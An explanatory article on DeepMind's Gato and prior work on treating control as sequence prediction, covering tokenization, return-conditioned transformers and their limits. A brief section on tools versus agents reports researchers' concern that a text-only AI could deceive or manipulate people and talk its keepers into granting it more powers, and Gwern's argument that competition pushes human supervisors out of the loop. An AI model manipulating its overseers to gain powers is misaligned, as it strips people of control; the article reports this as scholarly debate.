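# DeepMind's Gato: training one sequence model to act as a generalist agent

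## What Gato was and the debate it entered

Gato is a neural network that DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, announced on 12 May 2022. It could hold a simple conversation, write captions for photographs, play Atari video games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It did all of this with one set of weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine what a network computes. DeepMind's announcement, *A Generalist Agent* (2022), described it as a "generalist policy" that worked across many tasks, bodies and kinds of data. Gato responded to a line of conversation with words, to a game screen with a button press, and to readings from a simulated body with torques to apply to that body's joints.

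Gato could chat and write captions, but most of its training tasks involved control. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) lists 604 distinct tasks, 596 of which were control tasks that involved playing games, moving simulated bodies, navigating 3D worlds or operating robot arms.

Other researchers had already built systems that handled many tasks, and Reed and colleagues took care to say what Gato added. Laboratories commonly used one network design for many tasks but trained a separate copy for each, so applying the same design and settings to fifty Atari games produced fifty sets of weights. Some earlier agents shared weights across tasks, but only within a single family such as Atari games. A 2017 system called MultiModel shared most of its weights across eight speech, image and text tasks, none of which involved controlling anything. Gato used the same weights for hundreds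 of tasks spanning language, vision and control.

The paper tests the hypothesis that training can produce one agent that is generally capable on a large number of tasks, and that people can then adapt this agent, with little extra data, to an even larger number. It proposes to achieve both by using more data, computation and weights, and by continually widening the range of training tasks without losing performance on the old ones. High scores on the training tasks can support only the first part of the hypothesis. Testing the second part requires tasks that DeepMind kept out of the training data.

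Reed and colleagues gave several reasons for expecting a single model to work. Engineers would no longer have to design a special network for each domain. The model could learn from far more data because it would accept anything that can be written as a sequence. Language models had kept improving as they grew, and general methods that make good use of computation had tended to overtake specialised ones eventually. At the end of the paper, they predicted that by scaling up the same basic approach "we can build a useful general-purpose agent".

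Gato was a modest test of that forecast. DeepMind limited it to about 1.2 billion weights so it could run fast enough to control a real robot. The paper calls generalist models a proof of concept, names DeepMind's researchers as the intended users and reports no plan to release Gato to anyone else.

### The basic terms

Tokens are the discrete units into which engineers divide all data before a model processes it. In text, a token is usually a piece of a word, so "unstacked" might become "un", "stack" and "ed". For a game controller, a token can be a whole number that stands for "fire". Engineers can also turn a joint angle into a token by dividing the range of possible angles into narrow bins and recording the number of the bin it falls in.

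Next-token prediction means training a model to give high probability to each token in a recorded sequence, given the tokens before it. Take the sentence "the cat sat on the mat", and treat each word as one token. Given the first five words, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If "mat" receives 0.2, the penalty for that step is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly so that "mat" would receive more, and at a probability of 0.5 the penalty would be down to about 0.7. For a sequence of L tokens, s₁ to s_L, the steps add up:

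log p(s₁, …, s_L) = Σ log p(s_l | s₁, …, s_{l−1}), with l running from 1 to L.

Training increases this sum over a very large collection of sequences. A program can also use the trained model to generate a sequence by drawing a token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the end of the sequence and running the model again.

Gato uses a transformer, the network design that underlies modern language models. A transformer turns each token, which need not be a word, into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares a token with the tokens before it, weights each by how relevant it appears, and mixes in their information in those proportions. In "Paris is the capital of", a trained transformer can put a large weight on "Paris" and "capital" when it computes the probabilities for the next word.

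The remaining terms come from the study of control. A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. In the video game Pong, where a player moves a paddle to return a ball, one policy is "If the ball is above the paddle, move up; otherwise move down." A trajectory is the record of one run. For a game of Pong, it is the alternating sequence of screens and button presses from start to finish, sometimes with the points scored along the way.

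In reinforcement learning, a system learns its policy by trial and error from a reward signal. In a video game with a paddle, for example, the system at first moves the paddle at random. When a series of movements ends in a point, the algorithm makes those movements more likely in similar situations, and after many games the system plays well. The system generates its own experience and can discover tactics that nobody has shown it.

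In behaviour cloning, a model learns from recordings of an expert's play to predict which button the expert pressed at each screen, with no trial and error. This is next-token prediction with buttons in place of words. The training signal shows only which moves the expert made, not whether they were good, so the model's quality depends heavily on whose play was recorded.

Gato learned by behaviour cloning. Reed and colleagues trained it offline, on stored data alone. They say they chose this approach for simplicity and saw no reason in principle why reinforcement learning could not train the same network. Reinforcement learning did contribute indirectly, because the demonstrators in the simulated tasks were specialist AI agents that had each learned their own task by trial and error.

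### Tools and agents before Gato

The word "agent" in the paper's title was already contested. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. The institute expected such an AI to pursue a goal, with disastrous results unless the goal closely matched what people want. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected that ordinary software does not work this way. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity given the available data. A tool then explains the calculation to a person, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate these steps, they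 can leave out the execution. Karnofsky thought tools should be the "default picture" of advanced AI, and that they would be much safer. People racing for power might build agents anyway, but he doubted they would stop to apply any theory of safe goals, and thought security measures were a better defence against them.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents, partly for economic reasons. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the software can more than double the system's speed, so the owner has a reason to remove the supervisor. Customers would also rather be taken to their destination than given directions. The essay's other argument is that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from and try things that no record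 contains. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which Gwern counts as a tool's training, and went from professional to superhuman strength only by playing against itself.

Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether general AI had to take the form of a single agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a growing collection of services instead. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example is translation, which may require enormous knowledge of the world but ends once the translated text is produced. Some services would be agents with limited jobs. Drexler argued that a general, self-modifying agent would add little, because services that build new services would already cover whatever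 people needed. Gwern held that competition rewards taking people out of the loop, whereas Drexler held that buyers want particular tasks done well, which does not require a system with open-ended goals. Even so, Drexler saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

### Why language models looked like tools

By early 2022 the most general AI systems were language models, and they seemed to support Karnofsky's view. The best known was OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Philosophers On GPT-3*, David Chalmers described it as a scaled-up version of earlier models, a network of 175 billion parameters, or weights, trained on text to predict the next word. It was roughly 150 times the size of Gato. GPT-3 had acquired a surprising range of abilities without anyone giving it a task to accomplish in the world. It returned text, and a person read it and decided what to do.

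This was hard to reconcile with much of the existing work on AI risk. In *Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the opening post points out that researchers talked constantly about an AI's goals, utility function and capacity to deceive, none of which were visible in GPT-3. One participant offered a deliberately silly comparison with someone who fears that a better graphing calculator will murder its owner in order to multiply more numbers. The reply was that engineers know how a calculator works, whereas with GPT-3 they knew only what the training had reinforced, and a larger model might come to contain goal-directed behaviour that nobody had put there. That is a fair point about the limits of what anyone knew, but it isn't evidence that GPT-3 had goals. In *Janus Simulators*, Scott Alexander looked back on the models of early 2022 and thought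 it was a stretch to call even "complete this text" a goal, rather like calling physics an agent whose aim is to obey physical law.

The year before Gato, DeepMind safety researchers drew a related distinction in *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021). They used "language agent" for a system that can act only by outputting text, and "delegate agent" for one that takes physical actions on a person's behalf. The terms differ from Karnofsky's, since both kinds are called agents, but the reasoning is similar. They judged language agents "arguably safer" because a system confined to text has fewer ways to take control of its surroundings. But they warned that text can still deceive and manipulate, and that a sufficiently intelligent system might talk its keepers into giving it more powers. They also conceded that the boundary was fuzzy, since someone could connect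 a language model's output to a machine.

The view of language models as tools had a further weakness, which came from their training data. People write most of the text that these models train on, and people have purposes, so a model that predicts their words well must also predict what someone with a purpose would write next. In a note added to the essay after GPT-3 appeared, Gwern remarks on how well that model could imitate agents through prediction alone. GPT-3 imitated them only in text.

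DeepMind included motor commands in Gato's training data alongside sentences and captions, and trained the network to predict them all in the same way. When Gato produced a token that stood for a movement, the surrounding software sent it to the robot arm, which moved without a person considering the command first. That is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's description of a tool, which offers suggestions for a person to consider. Yet he describes an agent as picking actions because they maximise something, and DeepMind had trained Gato only to maximise the probability of the recorded tokens. This left open whether a model trained like a language model, but on records of acting, is still a predictor or is an agent.

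## Control treated as sequence prediction before Gato

Researchers had trained transformers on recorded behavior before DeepMind built Gato. In June 2021, two groups that included researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed treating control as sequence prediction. Both worked on offline reinforcement learning, in which a program must learn from recorded runs that are often mediocre.

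The usual approach was to learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow a given action in a given situation. An algorithm builds these estimates by working backwards, a method called dynamic programming. If a position leads to a reward of 10, a move that reaches it is worth about 10 too, and so is the move before that. The policy then takes whichever action has the highest estimate. This tends to go wrong when the system learns only from recorded data, because the estimate for an action that nobody recorded can be far too high, and picking the highest estimate favours those errors. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a leading method in 2021, addresses this by keeping its estimates deliberately low. The Berkeley groups instead tried training a model much as one trains a language model.

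### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, wrote down three items for every step of a recorded run: the return-to-go, the state and the action. The state is the situation at that step, such as a game screen or a set of joint angles. The return-to-go is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the run. A run of T steps becomes

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T, where R̂_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T.

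If a run earned rewards of 2, 0 and 3, its returns-to-go are 5, 3 and 3. Computing them requires the whole recording, since each depends on later rewards.

The model receives the last K steps, or 3K items, and training adjusts its weights to predict the recorded action at each step. For button presses the loss is the one used for words, averaged over the steps:

loss = −(1/K) Σ log p(a_t | earlier items, R̂_t, s_t).

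For continuous commands such as torques, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded numbers. Chen and colleagues did not train the model to predict states or returns, because doing so did not improve results.

To run the model, a person chooses a total return, such as an expert's score. The model receives this number and the starting state, and outputs an action. The environment returns a new state and a reward, and the program subtracts the reward from the requested return to get the next return-to-go. In the game Breakout, Chen and colleagues requested 90, so after a reward of 1 the return-to-go was 89. This repeats until the run ends. One network can therefore play well or badly on request, whereas ordinary behaviour cloning copies whatever mixture of good and bad play is in the data.

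A small example in the paper shows how this can extract good behaviour from poor data. The task is to reach a goal in as few moves as possible on a network of 20 points, some of them connected by one-way links. The reward is −1 for each step away from the goal and 0 for each step at the goal, so a higher return means a shorter path. The training data were 1,000 random walks of ten steps each. If a walk wanders for six steps and then reaches the goal in two more, those last two steps are a good route, and their high returns-to-go identify them as one.

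For this example only, Chen and colleagues trained the model to predict returns as well as actions, and did not give it the length of the shortest path. At each step, they multiplied the model's probability for each possible return by a weight that favored short paths. The weight for a path of k steps was proportional to (11 − k)¹⁰, so a two-step path got about 58 times the weight of a five-step path. Impossibly short paths remained unlikely because the model gave them almost no probability. The program drew a return from the adjusted probabilities and then an action to match. The paths it generated were nearly as short as possible. In 15.8% of cases, the path was not in any recorded walk but combined pieces of several.

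The larger tests compared the method with CQL and behaviour cloning. On Atari, Chen and colleagues used four games and 500,000 recorded steps from each, 1% of what another agent had seen while learning. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a professional player's score, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 at Breakout, against 211.1 for CQL and 138.9 for behaviour cloning. At Qbert it scored about 15, against 104.2 for CQL. Its scores were close to CQL's on the other two games. These figures are rough, since the Breakout score varied by nearly 100 points across three training runs.

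D4RL, a public collection of recorded runs, includes tests in which simulated bodies learn to run or hop. On these tests, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, while CQL averaged 63.9 and behaviour cloning about 48. In another 2021 comparison, which used a newer version of the benchmark, CQL scored 77.6, higher than the Decision Transformer's earlier result.

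The Decision Transformer's advantage was clearest when the reward arrived late. In a task called Key-to-Door, the player starts in a room with a key, crosses an empty room, and reaches a third room with a door, where it earns a reward only if it picked up the key. After training on 1,000 random runs, the Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time and CQL 13.1%. CQL has to pass the value of the door back through every intervening step, whereas the return-to-go already includes the final reward at the first step of a successful run.

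However, discarding the failures worked about as well. Behaviour cloning on only the successful Key-to-Door runs reached 69.9%. Across eight datasets with simulated bodies, cloning the best tenth of the data averaged 56.7 and the Decision Transformer 56.1. Filtering did badly on Atari, where the data were already scarce. On Pong, cloning the best tenth scored 2.5 and the Decision Transformer 106.1.

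The return label may have mattered more than the transformer. *RvS* (2021) groups the Decision Transformer with other methods that train a policy on a state and a desired outcome. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a small conventional network trained this way matched the Decision Transformer on most of the D4RL running tasks with far fewer weights. Access to earlier steps did help on Atari. When Chen and colleagues gave their model only the current step, its Pong score fell from 106.1 to 2.5.

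### The Trajectory Transformer

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, Janner, Li and Levine (2021) trained a transformer to predict states, actions and rewards using ordinary next-token prediction. They binned each continuous number into one token, so each step for a robot with eleven sensor readings and three motors takes fifteen tokens, including one for the reward.

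A model that predicts only actions can indicate what the demonstrator would have done next, but not what would have resulted. If the model also predicts states and rewards, a program can use it as a simulator, extending the sequence many steps ahead and adding up the predicted rewards before acting. Errors usually accumulate quickly in such simulations. When predicting the motion of a simulated humanoid, Janner and colleagues could not get an established method to stay accurate for more than a few dozen steps, while their own model's predictions still resembled the actual motion after 100 steps.

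Janner and colleagues turned these predictions into plans with beam search, a method used in language processing. A translation program using this method keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial sentences, repeatedly extending each by one token and keeping the most probable results. Janner and colleagues ranked candidates by reward instead. The model generates likely next steps for each partial plan. The program then adds the reward predicted so far to the model's estimate of the return still to come, and keeps the plans with the highest totals. Without that estimate, a short search would favour small immediate rewards over larger later ones. When the search ends, the program carries out only the first action of the best plan, observes the result and searches again.

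The model proposes the actions, so the plans stay close to behaviour in the data. A planner free to try any action would tend to find ones for which the model's predictions were too favourable. The same model can also imitate behaviour in the data if the program goes back to ranking plans by probability, or aim for a chosen final state if that state is placed at the start of the sequence.

Janner and colleagues compared their method with others on the D4RL running tasks and on AntMaze, in which a four-legged body must cross a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. The table gives the average scores.

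| Method | Running tasks | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 47.7 | 10.9 |
| CQL | 77.6 | 44.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | not listed | 63.2 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 11.8 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 78.9 | 84.0, with a value function |

On the running tasks, the sequence models performed about as well as CQL. The choice of bins could greatly affect the score. On one dataset, the score was 95.0 with bins that each held an equal share of the data, and 40.8 with bins of equal width, which were too coarse for precise movement.

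AntMaze is a harder test because the recordings rarely include a complete route. The Decision Transformer scored zero on all the medium and large mazes. The Trajectory Transformer did very well, but only after Janner and colleagues replaced its estimate of future return with a value function from implicit Q-learning, a dynamic programming method. They suggested that such a combination might be the most practical version of their idea. Planning with the Trajectory Transformer also took up to several seconds per action, too slow to control most machines in real time.

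### Requesting a lucky result

Return conditioning can favor worse actions when returns depend on chance, and more data cannot fix this. Suppose a safe action always yields a return of 5, while a gamble yields 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0, for an average of 1. The data contain 500 examples of each action, including about 50 gambles that yielded 10. If a user who wants the best result requests a return of 10, a model that has learned the data perfectly will always gamble, because every recorded run with that return was a gamble. Its average return will be 1, compared with 5 for the safe action.

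This is correct as a prediction, because a player whose run ended with 10 must have gambled. But requesting 10 does not make the gamble more likely to pay off.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general formula. With unlimited data, the model chooses action a in state s, for a requested return g, with probability

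π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s),

where β(a | s) is how often the demonstrators chose that action. For the gamble this is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1, and for the safe action 0.5 × 0 / 0.05 = 0.

Requesting 5 would solve this problem if the user knew that 5 was the best attainable average. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also describe a case in which no request works. Suppose one of two actions wins 90% of the time and the other wins 10%, but the demonstrators chose the worse action 90% of the time. Each action then accounts for half of the recorded wins. A model asked for a win therefore chooses each action half the time and wins half its games, although always choosing the better action would win 90%.

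They also proved a limit on the damage. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the average return falls short of the request by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²,

where ε is the chance that a step turns out differently from its normal result, α is the share of recorded runs that achieved the requested return, and H is the number of steps. The result assumes that the program lowers the request by each reward received, as the Decision Transformer does. With no chance events, ε is zero and the model delivers what the user requests, provided that some recorded run achieved it. Long tasks and rare returns make the guarantee much weaker.

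In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) proved a related result, that a model of this kind can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that a run achieved it reveals nothing about how chance events in the run turned out. A return of 10 in the example fails this condition because it reveals that the gamble succeeded. They also pointed out that the standard benchmarks had largely hidden the problem, since Atari games and simulated bodies are almost deterministic.

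Their remedy, ESPER, groups runs by what the player did, regardless of luck, and labels each run with the average return of its group. In the example, every gamble would get the label 1 and every safe choice the label 5, so a request for 5 would produce the safe action. Paster and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, in which chance decides where new tiles appear. ESPER won 81% of games, CQL 70% and ordinary return conditioning 57%. Return conditioning performed the same whether it was trained on 5% of the recordings or on all five million frames. ESPER has to learn which events depend on chance, and it can fail where those events are hard to model.

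A similar difficulty arises in games with opponents, where a high recorded return may only mean that the opponent played badly, as *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes.

### Joining parts of different runs

Even when chance plays no part, return conditioning can miss a good policy if the data contains it only in pieces. Suppose that all recorded runs from point A earn nothing. Half go straight to a dead end, and the other half go to point B and then take a wrong turn. Other runs start at B and reach the goal, earning 1. The best route from A goes through B to the goal, but no recorded run takes it.

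Dynamic programming finds the route easily. B is worth 1 because some runs from B reached the goal, so moving from A to B is also worth 1. Researchers call this way of combining separate runs stitching. Return conditioning uses the totals of whole runs, and every run from A has a total of 0, so a request for 1 at A matches nothing in the data. If the user requests 0 instead, the model goes to B half the time and then takes the wrong turn, because the request is still 0. Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who constructed an example of this kind, point out that a memory of earlier steps can make the problem worse. A Decision Transformer at B also has the earlier step from A in its input, and every recorded run that went from A to B then turned the wrong way.

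Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that had to move around a wall. In an easy version, following the usual path from the start led to a region where other runs showed the way to the goal. A memoryless return-conditioned model did almost as well as the value methods, but the Decision Transformer failed completely, reproducing the recorded runs from the start to their end without reaching the goal. When the researchers added runs that set off in the wrong direction, the memoryless model failed as well.

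This seems to conflict with the shortest-path example, where 15.8% of the paths combined pieces of different walks. Those paths probably arose because the program chose a new, optimistic return at every point instead of just subtracting rewards from the original request. Chen and colleagues did not choose returns this way in their main experiments. Random walks also pass through the same point from many directions, so the model was less likely to learn to associate one history with one continuation.

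Stitching matters more as tasks get longer. If success takes ten correct moves and a demonstrator has a one-in-ten chance of making each, a perfect run occurs on average once in ten billion attempts, whereas dynamic programming requires only that each correct move appear somewhere in the data.

### The method in 2025 and 2026

Researchers were still working on these problems in 2026, and many had brought back value estimates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching the "central limitation" of the approach. *QHyer* (2026) conditions a sequence model on learned value estimates and crosses a medium-sized AntMaze in which an earlier sequence model stops halfway. *ASTRO* (2025) instead does the stitching in the data, generating new runs that connect good segments of old ones before any policy trains on them.

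The requested return also had less influence than the 2021 results suggested. Chen and colleagues had found that the return their model achieved closely matched the requested one on several tasks, including the running task HalfCheetah. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) tested several versions of the Decision Transformer and found that changing the request had almost no effect on HalfCheetah. Yang and Zhang's own method trains a value function alongside the model and adds a penalty whenever a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value. They report better scores and much closer agreement between the requested and achieved returns.

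Another approach changes how the return enters the network. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) removes the return from the transformer's input sequence, leaving only observations and actions, and reports better D4RL results than the original Decision Transformer. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) also supplies the return from outside the sequence. *Decision Titan* (2026) keeps return conditioning and addresses long-term memory by training the model further while it runs.

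Researchers disagree about whether the Decision Transformer is worth using. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) recommended it for tasks with rare rewards and poor data. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) disagreed in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* On robot manipulation and running tasks with rare rewards, they discarded the low-scoring runs and trained a small conventional network to copy the rest. This network did as well as the Decision Transformer or better. The result fits what Chen and colleagues found on Key-to-Door in 2021, and it suggests that where good runs are plentiful, most of the performance comes from selecting them.

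### One network for 41 Atari games

In May 2022, the month DeepMind announced Gato, a Google Research team applied return conditioning to many games at once. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one transformer with 200 million weights on recordings of 41 Atari games and held out five others. The recordings came from agents that had each learned a single game by trial and error, and covered every stage from beginner to expert. They totaled 4.1 billion steps, or almost 160 billion tokens.

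Each step takes up 39 tokens: 36 for patches of the screen, and one each for the return-to-go, the action and the reward. The model sees four steps at a time. Unlike the original Decision Transformer, it receives the screen before the return and learns to predict the return, so nobody has to know in advance what a good score is in each game. While playing, the program takes the model's probabilities for the possible returns, which run from −20 to 100, and multiplies each by

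exp(10 × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)).

Every 12 extra points multiply a return's weight by about 2.7. At each step, the program draws a return from the adjusted probabilities, then an action to match. The aim is a return that is high but still plausible in the current situation.

This removes the need to choose a target by hand, but the problem of luck remains. In the example of the safe action and the gamble, with returns scaled from 0 to 10, the same rule would select a return of 10 about 94% of the time, so it would nearly always gamble. Atari games are a favourable test because they involve little chance.

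The network scored 126% of human level, averaged over the middle half of the games to limit the influence of extreme scores. The recordings it had learned from averaged 101% on the same measure. The network beat an otherwise identical behaviour cloning model in 31 of the 41 games, but agents trained for single games still did better overall. Performance rose steadily as Lee and colleagues increased the model from 10 million to 200 million weights, whereas CQL did not improve with size. They trained the largest model only once, because each run took eight days on 64 of Google's AI chips.

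To test transfer, they fine-tuned the model separately on each of the five remaining games with 1% of that game's recordings. It outperformed the other pretrained models they tried and a CQL agent trained from scratch on the same 1%. But all the games share the same 18 joystick actions, and Lee and colleagues cautioned that the results might not extend to more varied settings.

Like Gato, the system is a transformer with one set of weights, trained offline to predict tokens in recorded behaviour. Both receive images as patches, but Gato covered a far wider range of tasks and bodies. Lee and colleagues kept poor play in the training data and conditioned on return, whereas Reed and colleagues filtered it out. Lee and colleagues' experiments with a 40-million-weight model support both choices. Their return-conditioned model did better with all the data than with only the best tenth of the runs,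 but behaviour cloning, which Gato used, did better with the best runs alone.

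## How Gato turns text, images and actions into one training sequence

Gato's tasks used different formats, so Reed and colleagues had to convert words, pixels, joint readings and motor commands into tokens and put them in a single sequence before one network could learn from them all. Lee and colleagues had an advantage here because their Atari games all shared one format.

### Turning data into tokens

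A standard program called SentencePiece splits text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0 to 31,999. Discrete values, such as the buttons on a game controller, are already whole numbers, so Gato uses them directly, in the range from 0 to 1,023. The two ranges overlap, so the same token can stand for a word piece in a sentence and for "fire" in a game. The model has to predict from the rest of the sequence which kind of token should come next.

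The software cuts each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and orders them row by row, left to right from the top. An image 80 pixels wide and 64 high gives five columns and four rows, or 20 patches. Patches aren't numbered as word pieces are, because 256 coloured pixels can form far too many different patches to list. Gato's network processes the pixels directly instead.

Continuous values, such as joint angles and speeds, are harder to turn into tokens. Gato sorts them into 1,024 bins, and it uses the same bins for an angle that varies by hundredths and a reading that runs into the hundreds. If the bins divided the range from −256 to 256 equally, each would be half a unit wide, so angles of 0.1 and 0.4 would get the same token.

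Reed and colleagues solved this with the mu-law, a formula from telephony that gives small numbers finer bins than large ones. They adapted it from *WaveNet* (2016), which describes a model that generates raw audio one sample at a time. A sample can take 65,536 values, and the WaveNet researchers used the formula to reduce these to 256. The reconstructed sound was significantly better than with equal bins. Gato's version is

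F(x) = sgn(x) × ln(100|x| + 1) / ln(100 × 256 + 1),

where sgn(x) is the sign of x. It maps numbers between −256 and 256 to the range from −1 to 1, and the software clips anything larger. It then divides that range into 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 0.

Suppose a sensor on a simulated body reads 1.0. The top of the fraction is ln 101, about 4.615, and the bottom is ln 25,601, about 10.150, so F(1.0) is about 0.455. To find the bin, the software works out how far this lies along the range from −1 to 1:

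(0.4547 + 1) / 2 × 1,024 ≈ 744.8, which falls in bin 744.

Finally it adds 32,000, so that the bins do not overlap with the word pieces. The reading becomes token 32744.

Every reading from about 0.984 to 1.004 gets this token, so the precision near 1 is about 2%. The bins are 0.0002 wide near zero and about 2 wide near 100. For most purposes this is a sensible way to allocate 1,024 bins, since an error of 0.1 matters far more in a reading of 0.2 than in a reading of 100.

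Continuous actions skip the compression because they already lie between −1 and 1 in all of Gato's environments. The same number can therefore have different tokens as an action and as an observation. A torque command of 0.5 falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32768, while a sensor reading of 0.5 becomes token 32710.

Gato divides continuous values into bins, whereas the Decision Transformer outputs numbers such as torques directly. The WaveNet researchers had found that bins tend to work better even for continuous data, partly because a probability for each bin can represent a distribution of any shape. This helps a model imitate demonstrators who act differently from one another. If half of them steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a model trained to minimise squared error will output the average, which is straight ahead. A model with bins can give left and right half the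 probability each, then sample one of them.

The drawback is that sequences get long, because every number in every observation and action takes its own token. More recent robot models often compress actions first. *OAT* (2026), for example, trains a small network to summarise a chunk of consecutive actions in a few tokens, and a second network to turn those tokens back into movements.

### Order, position and the length of memory

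Timesteps appear in the sequence in chronological order. Within each timestep, the observation comes first, then a separator token, then the action. If the observation has several parts, such as a camera image and a set of joint angles, they appear in alphabetical order by name. The action has to come after the observation because Gato's transformer predicts each token only from the tokens before it.

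A token's meaning also depends on its position. In a list of joint readings, the same token could represent the angle of a knee or an ankle, depending on where it appears. Gato therefore adds a learned list of numbers, called a position encoding, to each observation token according to its place within the timestep. All action tokens share one encoding.

Each image patch also gets an encoding for its place in the picture. In the paper's example, one patch of the 80 by 64 image covers pixels 32 to 48 across and 16 to 32 down, or 40% to 60% of the width and 25% to 50% of the height. Gato divides each dimension into 128 positions, so the patch spans roughly positions 51 to 77 across and 32 to 64 down. During training the software picks a random position from each span, and when the model is in use it takes the middle, 64 across and 48 down. It then looks up a learned encoding for each position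 and adds both to the patch. Because the positions are fractions of the image, pictures of different sizes can use the same encodings.

Gato reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so the more tokens each observation takes, the fewer timesteps fit. In a game with an 80 by 64 screen, each timestep takes 22 tokens (20 for the image patches, one for the separator and one for the button press), so about 46 timesteps fit. The robot with eleven sensor readings and three motors from Janner and colleagues' work would take 15 tokens per timestep, including the separator, so 68 would fit. Large images leave room for far fewer. *RoboCat* (2023), a later robot system built on Gato's architecture, has the same 1,024-token limit and fits roughly three timesteps.

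Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) made a different trade-off in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*. Their open-source model, JAT, was inspired by Gato but represents each observation, whatever its size, as a single list of numbers, and each action as another. By their count, JAT can look back over 19 times as many steps as Gato in Atari games and more than 25 times as many in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. But JAT outputs a continuous action all at once and learns it by squared error, so unlike Gato, it can't represent two distinct alternatives.

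### Which tokens Gato learns to predict

Training on these sequences works as it does for a language model, with one important change. Reed and colleagues multiply the penalty for each token by a mask m, which is 1 for text and for recorded actions and 0 for everything else. For a batch of sequences numbered by b, with tokens numbered by l, the loss is

loss = −Σ_b Σ_l m(b, l) × log p(s_l | s₁, …, s_{l−1}).

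Gato therefore learns to predict text and actions, but not images, joint readings or other non-text observations. Training does not penalize errors in predicting those observations, but they still influence the actions Gato predicts because the model takes them as input.

In one timestep of the game described above, the model receives 20 image patches and a separator. The mask sets the loss for all 21 to zero, so only the button press contributes to the loss. An action with several parts adds one loss term for each part. The model predicts each part given the earlier ones, so the torque for the knee can depend on the torque just chosen for the hip.

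The mask also changes how much each kind of data contributes to training. A full sequence from this game contains about 46 predictions, while a full sequence of plain text contains more than a thousand. Text therefore made up a much larger share of Gato's training predictions than of its training sequences.

There was a practical reason not to train Gato to predict images. A model can predict text by assigning a probability to each of 32,000 word pieces, but there is no fixed list of possible image patches. Lee and colleagues skipped image prediction in their Atari model for the same reason, and because generating images would have needed a larger network. Reed and colleagues did not test predicting observations, but called it an interesting direction for future work.

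Later work suggests that Gato lost some performance because it wasn't trained to predict observations. Gallouédec and colleagues trained JAT on six control tasks with a loss that combined penalties for mispredicted actions and mispredicted observations. When the loss covered only actions, the model averaged 94.5% of the expert's score. Giving observations a weight of 0.005 and actions a weight of 0.995 raised the average to 99.1%, while equal weights seemed to hinder learning somewhat. Six tasks is a small sample, and Chen and colleagues had found no benefit from predicting states with the Decision Transformer. But the RoboCat researchers also saw an improvement after replacing Gato's patches with tokens from a VQ-GAN, a network that encodes images using a fixed vocabulary, so that a model can predict them in the same way as words.

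*A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (2023) describes a model with Gato's architecture that learns to predict observations and rewards, which Gato did not do. Like the Trajectory Transformer, this model can therefore serve as a simulator.

### The network and the training run

Gato turns each token into a list of 2,048 numbers before the transformer processes it. For word pieces, discrete values and bins, it looks up the list in a table learned during training. For image patches, it computes the list from the pixels using a small convolutional network, a design widely used for vision.

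The lists then pass through 24 layers. In each layer, 16 attention operations run in parallel, and each can draw on different earlier tokens. The layer then processes every token separately, expanding its list to 8,192 numbers and reducing it back to 2,048. The design resembles GPT-3 and other language models of the time. Gato could have used any network that can predict sequences, but Reed and colleagues say they chose a transformer because it is simple and scales well.

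Training took a million steps. At each step the model processed 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so over the whole run it read

1,000,000 × 512 × 1,024 ≈ 524 billion tokens.

Most recorded episodes and documents are much longer than 1,024 tokens, so Gato trained on randomly chosen stretches of that length. During training, it also skipped each attention or feedforward layer with a probability of 10% to make the network less dependent on any single layer.

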